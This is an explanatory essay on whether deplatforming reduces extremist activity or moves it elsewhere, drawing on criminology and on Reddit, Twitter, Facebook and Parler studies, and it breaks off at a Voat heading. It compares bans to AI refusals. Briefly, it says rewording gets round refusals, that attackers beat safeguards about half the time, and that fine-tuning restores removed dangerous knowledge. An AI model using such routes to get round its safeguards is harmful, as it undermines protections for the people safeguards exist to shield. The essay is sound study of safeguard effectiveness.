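# Whether deplatforming reduces extremist activity, and what that evidence says about AI refusals and misuse

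## What takedowns and refusals are, and how a reduction is told from a shift

Deplatforming means removing a user, group or community from an online service, or withdrawing the services a website needs to stay online. The standard objection to using it against extremists is that banned people go somewhere else. AI refusals face a similar objection. AI companies train their models to decline requests that could help someone do serious harm, but a person who is refused can reword the request, use another company's chatbot, or run a model at home that never refuses. In both cases, the question is whether the harmful activity shrinks or moves elsewhere.

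Removals usually reduce activity on the service that carries them out, but some of it tends to move elsewhere, and how much varies widely. After Parler, a fringe platform (a social media site with looser rules than the large ones), went offline in January 2021, its users' increased activity on other fringe platforms made up for the loss. It is much less certain that removals reduce offline violence. The evidence on AI is thinner still. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, found "important evidence gaps" about how well technical safeguards work in the real world.

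### Four kinds of removal

The smallest kind of removal is a ban on one account, such as Twitter's ban of Donald Trump in January 2021. In *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, Wei and Yang (2025) used web-tracking data from 12,400 US Twitter users to study whether ordinary users, whom Twitter had not banned, then moved to other sites. So the activity that moves after a removal can be the audience's as well as the banned person's.

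A platform can also remove an organisation's leaders and leave its followers alone. VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, lists a study of six such operations on Facebook, each targeting known members of hate organisations that the company had already banned. Such cases are useful for studying what followers do once their leaders are gone.

A third option is to close a whole community, as Reddit did with the forum r/The_Donald in June 2020. Members of a closed forum can keep their accounts, which makes it fairly easy to track their activity elsewhere on the site.

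A takedown is the largest kind of removal and targets an entire forum or website. The company that acts is often a supplier, such as the firm that hosts the site's files or the one that protects it from attacks, and the site's operators can look for a replacement. A successful takedown ends activity at the old address almost by definition, so researchers learn little from that drop. They need to measure activity at other addresses, and at the old one if the site comes back.

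### Refusal training and the layers around it

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline requests judged harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models. Engineers attached the company's written safety policy to a prompt, told a reasoning model to consult it, and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. Another model screened out unsafe answers. The engineers then trained on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the trained model would reason from the policy without being shown it. After that, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

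A weakness of refusals is that they depend on how the request sounds. In one comparison, Yuan and colleagues asked o3 the same technical question in two wordings. The model fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that hinted at harm. Someone who gets an answer by rewording a refused question has shifted to another route within the same chat.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the focus of safety training from the request to the answer. One scoring model rates the answer's safety (*s*) from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness (*h*) on the same scale, and the reward is *h* × *s*. To use invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe general overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. OpenAI also changed the policy's test to whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful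 action, so a question about car thieves' methods can get a broad summary but no working instructions. This test is close to the idea of uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could achieve with other available means.

OpenAI compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In a controlled pair of models, the new training gave safer answers to ambiguous prompts and about equally safe ones to openly malicious prompts. This is a decent test of the models' answers, but nobody tracked what the users did next. The new training also makes the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, a less useful measure than it was, because a harmless partial answer doesn't count as a refusal but may prevent as much misuse as one.

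Other protections sit around the trained model:

- Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. They leave the model itself unchanged.
- An account ban is ordinary deplatforming. A refusal costs the user one answer, while a ban costs them the service, at least until they open a new account.
- Limits on access work earlier, by deciding who may use a model or a particular ability at all.

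Developers use several such layers because each one lets some misuse through. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Most of this depends on the model being closed, meaning that people can reach it only through a provider, who can log, restrict or end their use. Developers publish open-weight models as files that anyone can run and alter, and they cannot recall those files. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed the removal with fewer than 100 training examples. They estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. Someone refused by a closed model can therefore switch to an open-weight one, and how much capability they lose depends on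 that gap.

### Counting what moved

A takedown or refusal changes activity by *A* in the place where it happens and by *B* everywhere else. The net effect is *A* + *B*. The share of the local drop that reappears elsewhere, called the displaced share, is −*B*/*A*.

Suppose a platform bans a forum and hateful posts there fall by 800 a week, compared with what would have happened anyway. Three invented outcomes:

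| Displacement | *A* | *B* | Net effect | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −800 | +800 | 0 | 100% |
| Partial | −800 | +200 | −600 | 25% |
| None | −800 | 0 | −800 | 0% |

*B* can also fall outside that range. If *B* were +1,000, the ban would have made things worse by 200 posts a week. If *B* were negative, other places would have improved too. The same calculation applies to an AI refusal, where the misuse avoided is what the person would have done with the model's help, minus what they do with another tool instead. Misuse here means using an AI system to cause or prepare serious harm to others, so a request that only breaks a provider's rules doesn't count.

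The sum counts every post or crime equally, though some do more harm than others. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, distinguishes benign displacement, such as robbers turning to petty theft, from malign displacement, in which the relocated crime does more damage than the original. A hateful forum that loses most of its readers in a move might be a benign case online. But if the remaining members begin planning attacks in private, the total could fall even though the group has become more dangerous.

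### What criminologists found when crime was blocked

Long before platforms did, police faced the objection that enforcement just moves the problem elsewhere, and criminologists have spent decades testing it. Guerette's guide lists five ways an offender can adapt: by changing the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Online, a banned user can similarly switch platforms or adopt coded language, and someone refused by one AI model can try another.

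*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the most cited count of displacement, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Many of the evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, which gave 572 checks in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. The opposite appeared in 27%, an improvement in places or times that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One explanation for diffusion is that offenders don't know exactly where a crackdown ends and overestimate its reach. Displacement to other places was on average smaller than the local reduction in crime in the 13 studies with enough data to compare them.

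The research behind those percentages covers some kinds of displacement much more than others. In the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, nearly half of the checks (272) were for movement to another place, and 23% found it. Only 49 were for a change of method, the kind that matters most for AI refusals, and 22% found one. The evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest. According to the Center's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded whether the data were "consistent with" displacement, and many of the original studies had designs too weak to establish whether it occurred. Offenders who move to another jurisdiction, or to crimes that victims rarely report, may not appear in the data.

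Later reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of police work concentrated on small high-crime places. Of 78 tests, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime, and nearby areas were more likely to improve than to get worse. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found displacement uncommon. A summary by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it. This higher share isn't directly comparable with Guerette and Bowers's figure, because CREST counted studies and they counted individual checks. A study that looks for displacement in four ways and finds it in one would give a rate of 100% by CREST's method and 25% by theirs. CREST also found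 signs of diffusion of benefits in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it.

A real case shows the adjusted sum at work. In a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners tried everything from better lighting to youth outreach, recorded crimes fell from 207 to 110. In the surrounding area they fell from 178 to 157, while in a comparison area they rose from 308 to 318. If the first two areas had followed the comparison area's slight rise, they would have had about 214 and 184 crimes. So *A* is about −104 and *B* about −27, and Guerette puts the total at 131 crimes prevented. The displaced share comes out at about −26%, the minus sign meaning that benefits spread. (The guide also uses an index of displacement that crime scientists in the United Kingdom developed. That index has the opposite sign, and the guide prints it as 0.411 for this case, but the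 figures it gives work out to 0.26.)

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Bogotá. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both, or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets but appeared to move to nearby ones, especially property crime. The results rule out a total reduction of more than 2%. A randomized study this large can detect spillovers that a study of a few street corners would miss, so it deserves a lot of weight against the many smaller, weaker studies. However, it covers only one city, and Braga and colleagues note that the extra municipal services produced negligible visible improvement.

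In the working-paper version, Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move elsewhere more readily than crimes of passion. Committed extremists have such a motive, and they can reach another platform in a few clicks, whereas distance helps keep street crime from moving. Casual followers are less likely to move, and moving an entire audience is hard. The crime research is therefore good evidence against the claim that blocked activity always reappears in full, but we can't use it to estimate what share moves after a forum is banned, let alone after a chatbot refuses a request.

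### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Both *A* and *B* are changes relative to what would have happened if nobody had acted. Researchers can't observe that, so they have to estimate it, and much of the work on removals uses one of two designs.

In an invented case, a platform removes a group's leaders, and posts on the group's pages fall from 1,000 a week to 600. Over the same weeks, posts also fall in two similar groups that the platform left alone, from 600 to 540 in the first and from 1,100 to 900 in the second.

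Difference-in-differences compares the before-and-after change in the affected group with the change in similar unaffected ones. The affected group lost 400 posts a week and the other two lost an average of 130, so the estimated effect is a drop of 270. This works only if all three groups would have changed by the same amount without the removal, an assumption known as parallel trends. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out, nobody can test this assumption directly, because it concerns something that never happened. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the removal, which helps but doesn't prove that they would have continued to. This is a real concern with extremist groups, because platforms tend to act just after a spike in activity that might have faded by itself. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*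 (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) reviews newer methods for cases where trends may not be parallel, or where the action reaches different groups at different times.

Synthetic control replaces the plain average with a weighted one, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the affected group before the event. Here 20% of the first group and 80% of the second gives 120 + 880 = 1,000 posts, an exact match. After the event, the same mix gives 108 + 720 = 828. The affected group had 600, so the estimated effect is a drop of 228. *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control* (2023) states that some mix must reproduce the affected group's record before the event, and that the same mix must keep tracking what that record would have been without the event. Matching a year of weeks is more persuasive than matching a single week, as this example does, because a single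 week is trivial to match. Because the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, a forum more extreme or more active than every candidate for comparison has no valid match.

Displacement is a problem for both designs because the similar groups that make the best comparisons are also where people are most likely to go. Suppose that 100 of the second group's 900 later posts came from members of the affected group who moved there after the removal. Without those posts, the second group would have fallen to 800, the mix would have come to 748, and the true local effect would be a drop of 148 instead of 228. Counting the 100 posts that moved, the net effect is a drop of only 48, so the researcher's estimate of 228 would be nearly five times the real reduction.

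Researchers can drop the contaminated groups, but according to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), a good match often depends on those groups. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) identifies them by predicting each comparison group's later numbers from its earlier ones, and excludes any group whose numbers don't match the prediction. Neither method helps with people who have left the platform's data altogether. To measure that part of *B*, researchers have to recognise the same people on another site, or at least find a jump in activity there that nothing else explains.

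## What removal does on the platform that removes

The local change, *A*, is the easier part of the sum to measure because the platform that acts still holds the data. A removal can lower activity there in three ways. It eliminates the banned material and whatever its makers would have posted there next. The people who used to read and share that material come across less of it. And the users who stay may change what they post.

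Only the disappearance is guaranteed, so a study that lumps the three together can report a huge drop even if nobody behaves any differently.

### Reddit's forum bans

People who stay on a platform after their forum is closed are easiest to follow on Reddit. In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people with over 150,000 subscribers, and in August it closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined the 25,558 accounts that had posted at least five times in either forum. It matched each one with a user of neighbouring forums who had a similar account age, number of posts and score from other users.

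After the bans, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. The bans made no clear difference to how much the remaining users posted.

To measure hate speech, the researchers had a program pick the 100 words most distinctive of each forum, then kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, which left 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Before the bans, the affected users wrote these words more often than their matches did. Afterwards that gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate users and 81% for r/CoonTown users. With the unfiltered lists it shrank by 82% and 59%, so the paper's headline figure of "at least 80%" holds for both forums only with the filtered words.

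Much of this drop comes from the disappearance of the forums themselves. The counts from before the bans cover everything these people wrote on Reddit, including their posts in the two forums, and the word lists came from those same forums. Someone who used slurs only in r/CoonTown would show a 100% drop without changing how they wrote elsewhere.

The better evidence comes from the forums where users of the banned forums went next. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate users had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown users had done so. Hate words did not become significantly more common in these forums, among either the newcomers or the regulars. Replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2 closed or died out within weeks. The study used a fixed list of hate words, which would miss new slang, but it seems the behaviour didn't simply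 move to other forums.

Five years later, Reddit acted on a much larger scale. On 29 June 2020 it prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums, including r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular users of the 15 most popular closed forums for seven months before and seven months after the ban. It avoided the counting problem by comparing only the comments these users made elsewhere on Reddit. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which roughly means rude or abusive language.

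About 16% of the users did not comment again during those seven months, and they had been somewhat more toxic than the rest. Among those who stayed, toxicity fell by 6.6% on average. But the study had no comparison group, so other events in 2020 may have contributed to these changes.

*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, added a comparison group of 16,955 regular users of three huge general forums, such as r/politics. Fewer than 2% of these users disappeared, so the departures from the banned forums do look like a response to the ban. With the comparison group included, the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%. The comparison matters even more for activity, because affected users' comments elsewhere on Reddit fell by 32% while the comparison group's fell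 by 28%. Researchers should expect some decline in any group they pick for having been active.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, studied the same ban using nearly every public Reddit comment from 2020 and got partly different results. They compared about 189,000 people who had commented in the banned forums early that year with users of the rest of the site. After the ban, the heaviest users of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments elsewhere, an increase that came from members of left-wing forums. Affected users as a whole used about 20% fewer slurs outside the banned forums. The drop held even among people commenting in the same discussion, so it wasn't just a result of affected users moving to politer forums.

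Di Lizia and Shevchenko say that the earlier Reddit studies failed to exclude the banned forums. This is true of Chandrasekharan and colleagues, but Cima and colleagues did exclude them when they compared toxicity. The gap between 20% and 4% more likely comes from the difference in measures. Counting slurs captures only a narrow kind of speech, whereas a toxicity score averages over everything a person writes, most of it harmless.

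Oddly, the newer study found that slur use fell no further among people who had spent most of their time in the banned forums than among occasional visitors. The paper takes this to mean that any exposure matters more than the amount. It could also mean that something else contributed to the fall, such as the sitewide rule against hateful content that Reddit introduced on the same day.

On this evidence, people who stay after a forum ban clean up their language by perhaps 4% to 20%, depending on the measure. The 80% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much they changed.

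### When a famous account disappears

When a platform bans a well-known person, their followers remain but lose the account they had gathered around. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, studied three such bans: the radio host and conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, the commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. They collected over 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban. For each man, they also tracked tweets about a similar figure whom Twitter had not banned.

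| Banned person | Date of ban | Tweets about him | The same, relative to a similar figure | Supporters' tweets (median change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Jones | September 2018 | −87% | −64% | −9.3% |
| Milo Yiannopoulos | July 2016 | −90% | −81% | −10.0% |
| Owen Benjamin | April 2018 | −98% | −79% | −18.5% |

The average fall of 92% in tweets about the men overstates the effect of the bans. Each ban followed a burst of bad publicity, and opponents who had been calling for a ban stopped once it happened. The comparison figures correct for trends across Twitter, but not for that spike. People also can't reply to a banned account, and tweets that named Jones's account fell from about 520 a day to 3. Still, falls of 64% to 81% are large, and they lasted for months. They make it hard to believe that banning these men drew more attention to them, at least on Twitter.

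The results for supporters are weaker. Jhaver and colleagues identified 9,066 of them, and their typical score for severe toxicity fell by between 1% and 13%, depending on which man they supported. This part of the study had no comparison group. The data also left out anyone Twitter had banned by the time of collection, many months after the removals, so supporters who reacted by breaking the rules may be missing. The researchers also tracked 20 words and hashtags associated with the men's ideas. They estimated that the removals reduced the use of 13 and increased the use of the other seven, including #chemtrails. Several, such as "triggering", also have ordinary uses, so these estimates are weak evidence about the spread of the men's ideas.

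### Removing the leaders of hate groups from Facebook

Researchers outside a company can usually see what people post but not what they read. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, could see both because they worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. They studied the six Facebook operations mentioned earlier. In each one, the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once.

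For each removal, they defined the audience as people who had seen more than four of the removed members' posts in the previous month or had interacted with those members directly. They tracked a random tenth of each audience, 26,359 people in total, daily for 44 days.

Because the removals happened at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare audiences that had lost their leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. According to Thomas and Wahedi, the timing depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, not on how the audiences were behaving, and all six audiences' views of hateful content had followed similar trends beforehand. This makes the study's causal evidence stronger than that of most studies of bans.

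After a removal, audience members viewed nearly 0.5 fewer hateful items per day, a fall of roughly 10% from an average of 4.9. The fall persisted when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had posted, so the disappearance of those posts can't be the whole explanation. Audience members could have sought out similar hateful posts by others to replace what they lost, but on average they didn't.

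Their own posting changed less. They posted slightly less hateful content, but they also posted less overall, so the hateful share stayed the same.

The researchers counted content as hateful if it scored above a threshold on Facebook's own classifier. They got similar results with a list of slurs, phrases and organisation names drawn from outside databases, which partly addresses the concern about relying on that classifier. But Meta doesn't release the individual data, so outsiders can't check the analysis, and the company had an interest in showing that its removals work. Six removals is also a small number to generalise from. I would still not dismiss the study, because nobody outside the company could have measured what people viewed on this scale.

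### Backlash among close followers

The Facebook averages combine two opposite reactions. People who had seen little or none of the organisation's content shortly before the removals went on to view and post less hateful content. Those who had seen the most viewed and posted more of it, and interacted more with the rest of the audience.

To find out whether this lasted, Thomas and Wahedi extended the period to 73 days. All six audiences had lost their leaders by then, so the researchers sampled new comparison groups from Facebook users with similar interests and levels of activity who had not been viewing the same content. Over the longer period, the closest followers also viewed and posted less hate than the comparison groups implied they otherwise would have. The backlash had faded within two months. It also did not appear under one of the alternative statistical models, so its size is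 less certain than that of the overall decline.

Thomas and Wahedi interpret the backlash as a sign that these followers had no other platform ready, because otherwise their activity on Facebook would have dropped at once. This inference is weak, because people can complain on Facebook while joining a channel elsewhere.

Other bans produced similar reactions. In the Twitter study, about 31% of supporters posted significantly more after Twitter banned the man they followed, while 43% posted significantly less. Cima and colleagues found that after Reddit's 2020 ban, toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 for about 5% of the users who stayed. The typical score before the ban was 0.137. Some of those increases are probably noise, because the average score of someone who rarely comments can change a lot by chance. In the follow-up, Cima and colleagues found that most users who became much more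 toxic did not become much more active or attract much more engagement, which limited the damage they could do.

### The removals after 6 January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Twitter banned Donald Trump and removed about 70,000 other accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) measured the reach of misinformation afterward in a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Scimex's news summary of the study, *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, puts the panel at 599,686 people in the United States who had posted at least one web link during the 2020 election cycle. Twitter removed 1,361 of them.

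Removing the users necessarily removed the misinformation they circulated. McCabe and colleagues found that people who had followed the removed accounts also circulated less misinformation. The loss of a source explains this, because a follower who mainly passed on other people's posts now had fewer to pass on. Many misinformation spreaders whom Twitter had not removed also left the platform.

The researchers could not say how large an effect the removals had, because the riot, the removals and the inauguration all happened within days of each other. Someone who shared claims of a stolen election throughout December and stopped in mid-January may have stopped because Twitter had removed the accounts they relied on. But the riot may also have shocked them or made them afraid of legal trouble, or they may have seen no point in continuing once the new president took office. Comparing followers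 of the removed accounts with other users doesn't separate these explanations, because those followers were also the people most caught up in the events.

One way round this is to compare the platform with another whose users lived through the same events. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) paired 762 Twitter users with Reddit accounts that had shared news of a similar political slant during 2020. Straight after the removals, the news that the Twitter users shared became more partisan, while the news shared on Reddit became less so. Within a few weeks, the Twitter users were sharing news that was no more partisan than before the removals.

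That pattern resembles the short backlash on Facebook, and the riot alone doesn't easily explain it. But the Twitter users were only loosely matched with Reddit users, since their stated politics predicted their own news sharing but not that of their Reddit counterparts. The study also measured the slant of news links rather than misinformation or hate. Buntain and Snegovaya say the results are not explicitly causal.

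### When neighbouring accounts gain

In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion about the same platform. They collected over 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and narrowed them to those about COVID vaccines. They sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, then used each community's earlier record to forecast what it would have done without Twitter's interventions.

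The community that included Trump shrank sharply. After 8 January, the odds that a tweet in the sample came from it were 0.14 times the forecast. But nearby communities grew. From March 2021 to November 2022, Twitter had a "five strikes" policy of removing accounts that repeatedly posted medical misinformation. During that period, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times for one of right-wing commentators. Both communities also linked to less reliable sites than before, and their retweets per follower rose, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much.

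The same happened with vaccine sceptics. Tweets from the most prominent American sceptics, who were the most likely targets of the policy, fell as a share of the total, but the share from all sceptical communities rose from about 25% to about 60% by the end of 2022.

Broniatowski and colleagues blame Twitter's design. Any account can retweet any other, so an audience that loses one source can quickly find another. Reddit is organised more like a tree, so closing a forum cuts off a branch. This fits the more favourable Reddit results, but a few platforms studied at different times and on different subjects are a weak test of the theory.

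The removals may not have caused the growth. The 60% is a share, so it would rise if supporters of vaccination lost interest, even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. The vaccine rollout also began at about the same time as the crackdown and may have stirred up sceptics more than anyone else. Broniatowski and colleagues avoid causal language for reasons like these. But they argue that an outside event could hide a real benefit only if it affected the sceptics alone, at the right moment and for about two years, which they find implausible. I think it is fairly plausible that a long public argument over vaccination had that effect.

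Even so, the result exposes a gap in the other Twitter studies. The removed accounts and their followers can spread less misinformation while accounts that Twitter left alone attract the attention instead. A study that covers only the people closest to a ban will miss this displacement within the platform. The Facebook audiences showed no such substitution over 73 days, but they had lost the organisers of hate groups, who may be harder to replace than famous people in a political argument with many other participants.

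### What one platform's records leave out

Single-platform data count a person who leaves as having zero activity. About 11% of r/fatpeoplehate's users, or some 2,400 accounts, left Reddit beyond normal turnover. Researchers can't tell from Reddit's records whether these people stopped posting such content or moved to another site to post it. They also can't reliably identify people who came back under a new name, because they track accounts rather than people. Those who leave matter out of proportion to their number, because the users who left after the 2020 ban were more toxic than those who stayed.

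The records also miss private messages, and they don't show whether people have changed their minds or have just learnt what they can no longer say in public. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* points out that looking only at the benefits to users of mainstream platforms leaves out the effects on the rest of the social media ecosystem, including the fringe platforms that some banned users join. Even a well-measured fall on Reddit, Facebook or Twitter is an estimate of *A*, and it is compatible with almost any value of *B*.

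## Where removed users go, and whether total activity falls

Platforms rarely share the data needed to estimate *B*, the change in activity elsewhere, so researchers use other sources. Some use paid panels whose members let a company track all their browsing. Others match usernames across two sites or use public measures such as Google searches. Their estimates of how much activity moves range from nearly all to very little. The differences depend a lot on who used the place that closed and where else they could go.

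### The Parler shutdown

Parler had around 2.3 million daily users in January 2021 and a reputation for attracting conspiracy theorists and far-right extremists. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Limits of Deplatforming* (2023), Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores after finding evidence that extremists had used it to plan the Capitol attack. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 11 January, and it stayed offline until 25 February.

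*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) measured what Parler's users did in those six weeks. The study used two Nielsen panels, with 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users, and counted visits to Parler and ten other fringe platforms, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan. These counts include people who only read.

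Across both panels, more people visited fringe platforms on a typical day during the shutdown than before it. That alone doesn't show that the shutdown backfired, because the riot had put these sites in the news and may have drawn in people who had never used Parler. So the researchers picked out 135 desktop and 209 mobile panellists who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. They compared them with 265 and 387 people who had used other fringe platforms that month but had spent little or no time on Parler, matching the groups on demographics and earlier activity. The model is a difference-in-differences regression:

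*Yᵢₜ* = γ*Pₜ* + λ*Tᵢ* + δ*PₜTᵢ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

- *Yᵢₜ* records whether person *i* visited a given site, or any of a group of sites, on day *t*.
- *Pₜ* is 0 in December and 1 during the shutdown, so γ is the change over that time among the comparison users.
- *Tᵢ* is 1 for Parler users and 0 for comparison users, so λ is the gap that already existed between the two groups.
- *PₜTᵢ* is 1 only for Parler users during the shutdown. Its coefficient, δ, is the extra change in that group, which is the estimated effect.
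- ε*ᵢₜ* is whatever variation the other terms leave unexplained.

Parler users' activity changes by γ + δ and comparison users' activity by γ, so subtracting one from the other leaves δ. (The published equation has no constant for the comparison group's starting level, but a constant would cancel out in the subtraction.)

The researchers estimated δ separately for Parler, for the other fringe platforms, and for all of them together. The results below are percentage-point changes in the chance of a visit on a given day, with 95% confidence intervals.

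| Panel | Parler | Other fringe platforms | All fringe platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | Small, not significant |
| Mobile | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) | Small, not significant |

One person can visit several sites in a day, so the first two columns can't validly be added (which would give +3.5 on desktop and −1.7 on mobile) or used to work out displaced shares (which would give 147% and 90%).

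In an invented group of ten people, daily use looks like this: one visits only Parler, three visit both Parler and Gab, two visit only Gab, and four visit neither. Parler then closes, and the person who used only Parler switches to Gab. Daily use of Parler falls by 40 percentage points and daily use of Gab rises by 10, for a net change of −30. But six people were active each day before the closure and six are active after it, so the share of people using at least one of the platforms has not changed.

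The direct estimate for all fringe platforms is the one to rely on because it counts each person once a day. It is based on a few hundred people, so it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. It also treats a one-minute visit the same as a day of constant posting.

A bigger concern is that Twitter had banned Trump and begun removing thousands of other accounts just before Parler went offline. If Parler's users cared more about those bans than the comparison users did, they might have moved to Gab in large numbers even if Amazon had not taken Parler offline. The shutdown could then have reduced their activity while their reaction to Twitter's bans offset the drop. The two groups followed similar trends in December, but that is weak evidence that they would have reacted similarly to the events of January. Even so, this study is the best evidence of nearly complete displacement,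 because it covers eleven platforms at once.

### Leaving a site and adding a site

Parler's users had to go elsewhere to carry on. But when a platform bans one person, everyone else can stay, and can also try a new site without leaving the old one. Wei and Yang therefore treat leaving and joining as separate processes.

After Twitter banned Trump, the US Twitter users studied viewed about as many Twitter pages as before, then slightly fewer over the following weeks. Their page views on 28 alternative sites jumped 6%, then gradually fell back. People who began using those sites more did not noticeably cut down on Twitter.

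The increase was concentrated among people who read right-leaning news. In that group, the proportion using alternative social media on a given day rose by about 9 percentage points, and by about 12 among those who had read at least ten pages of such news. The same readers visited alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times less often, so some of the new activity may have replaced visits to other alternative sites. Keen readers of left-leaning news used Twitter more after the ban.

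The study's baseline was only the first five days of January, which include a public holiday. As a check, Wei and Yang ran the same analysis on YouTube, which banned Trump five days after Twitter did and where he had far fewer followers. As they had expected, most of the effects did not appear there. The slight decline in use did, so the drop on Twitter may have had another cause.

People also join new sites without leaving old ones when no ban is involved. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) followed about 2,000 Twitter users who joined Mastodon, a rival network, and found that 99% were still active on Twitter afterwards. These users weren't extremists, but the result suggests that a new account on a fringe platform doesn't always mean someone has left a mainstream one.

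Some users are much more likely than others to move to a fringe platform after a ban. In *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) studied regular users of two closed Reddit forums, including r/fatpeoplehate. Of the 8,168 r/fatpeoplehate users in the analysis, 916 went on to post at least five times on the fringe platform Voat under the same username. This count is a minimum because it excludes anyone who changed their username.

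In both forums, the people who moved had written more toxic and more emotional posts than those who stayed, and had taken part in a narrower range of other forums. Reddit seems to have kept people partly by offering them other forums to use. Having already talked to people on the new site did not predict joining it. According to the published coefficients, it did predict using both sites afterwards, but one passage of the paper contradicts this.

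### What makes a destination usable

People can move to another site only if it stays online and they know it exists. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, found that many users used Facebook and Twitter to advertise their new accounts on other sites while they still had an audience there. Public Facebook posts that mentioned both Rumble and politics peaked at over 1,100 on 13 January 2021. Links to Parler virtually disappeared from Twitter once Parler was offline.

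Gab was still running, and it gained the most attention. Its users wrote about 58,000 public posts a day in the month before the riot and 129,000 in the month after. By April the figure had fallen to 74,000, so more than three-quarters of the increase had gone. Buntain and colleagues don't attribute these changes to the bans alone, because the riot and the news coverage happened at the same time. Given this later decline, the Parler study probably measured displaced activity near its peak, since it stopped when Parler came back in late February.

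People are more likely to stay on a new site if they can't go back to the old one. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* studied Gettr, a close copy of Twitter that launched in July 2021. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. The others were still active on Twitter, where 69% of them posted on an average day. Twitter let them argue with political opponents, who were scarce on Gettr.

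In January 2022, the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, drew in a wave of new users, and quit ten days later after criticising the site. Many new and existing users drifted away, but banned users who had joined the previous July left no faster than before.

Twitter didn't choose whom to ban at random, so the banned users may have been more dedicated to begin with. The study also includes only people who had already joined Gettr, so it is good evidence about who stays on a new platform but doesn't show what proportion of banned users go there.

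### Voat in 2015 and in 2018

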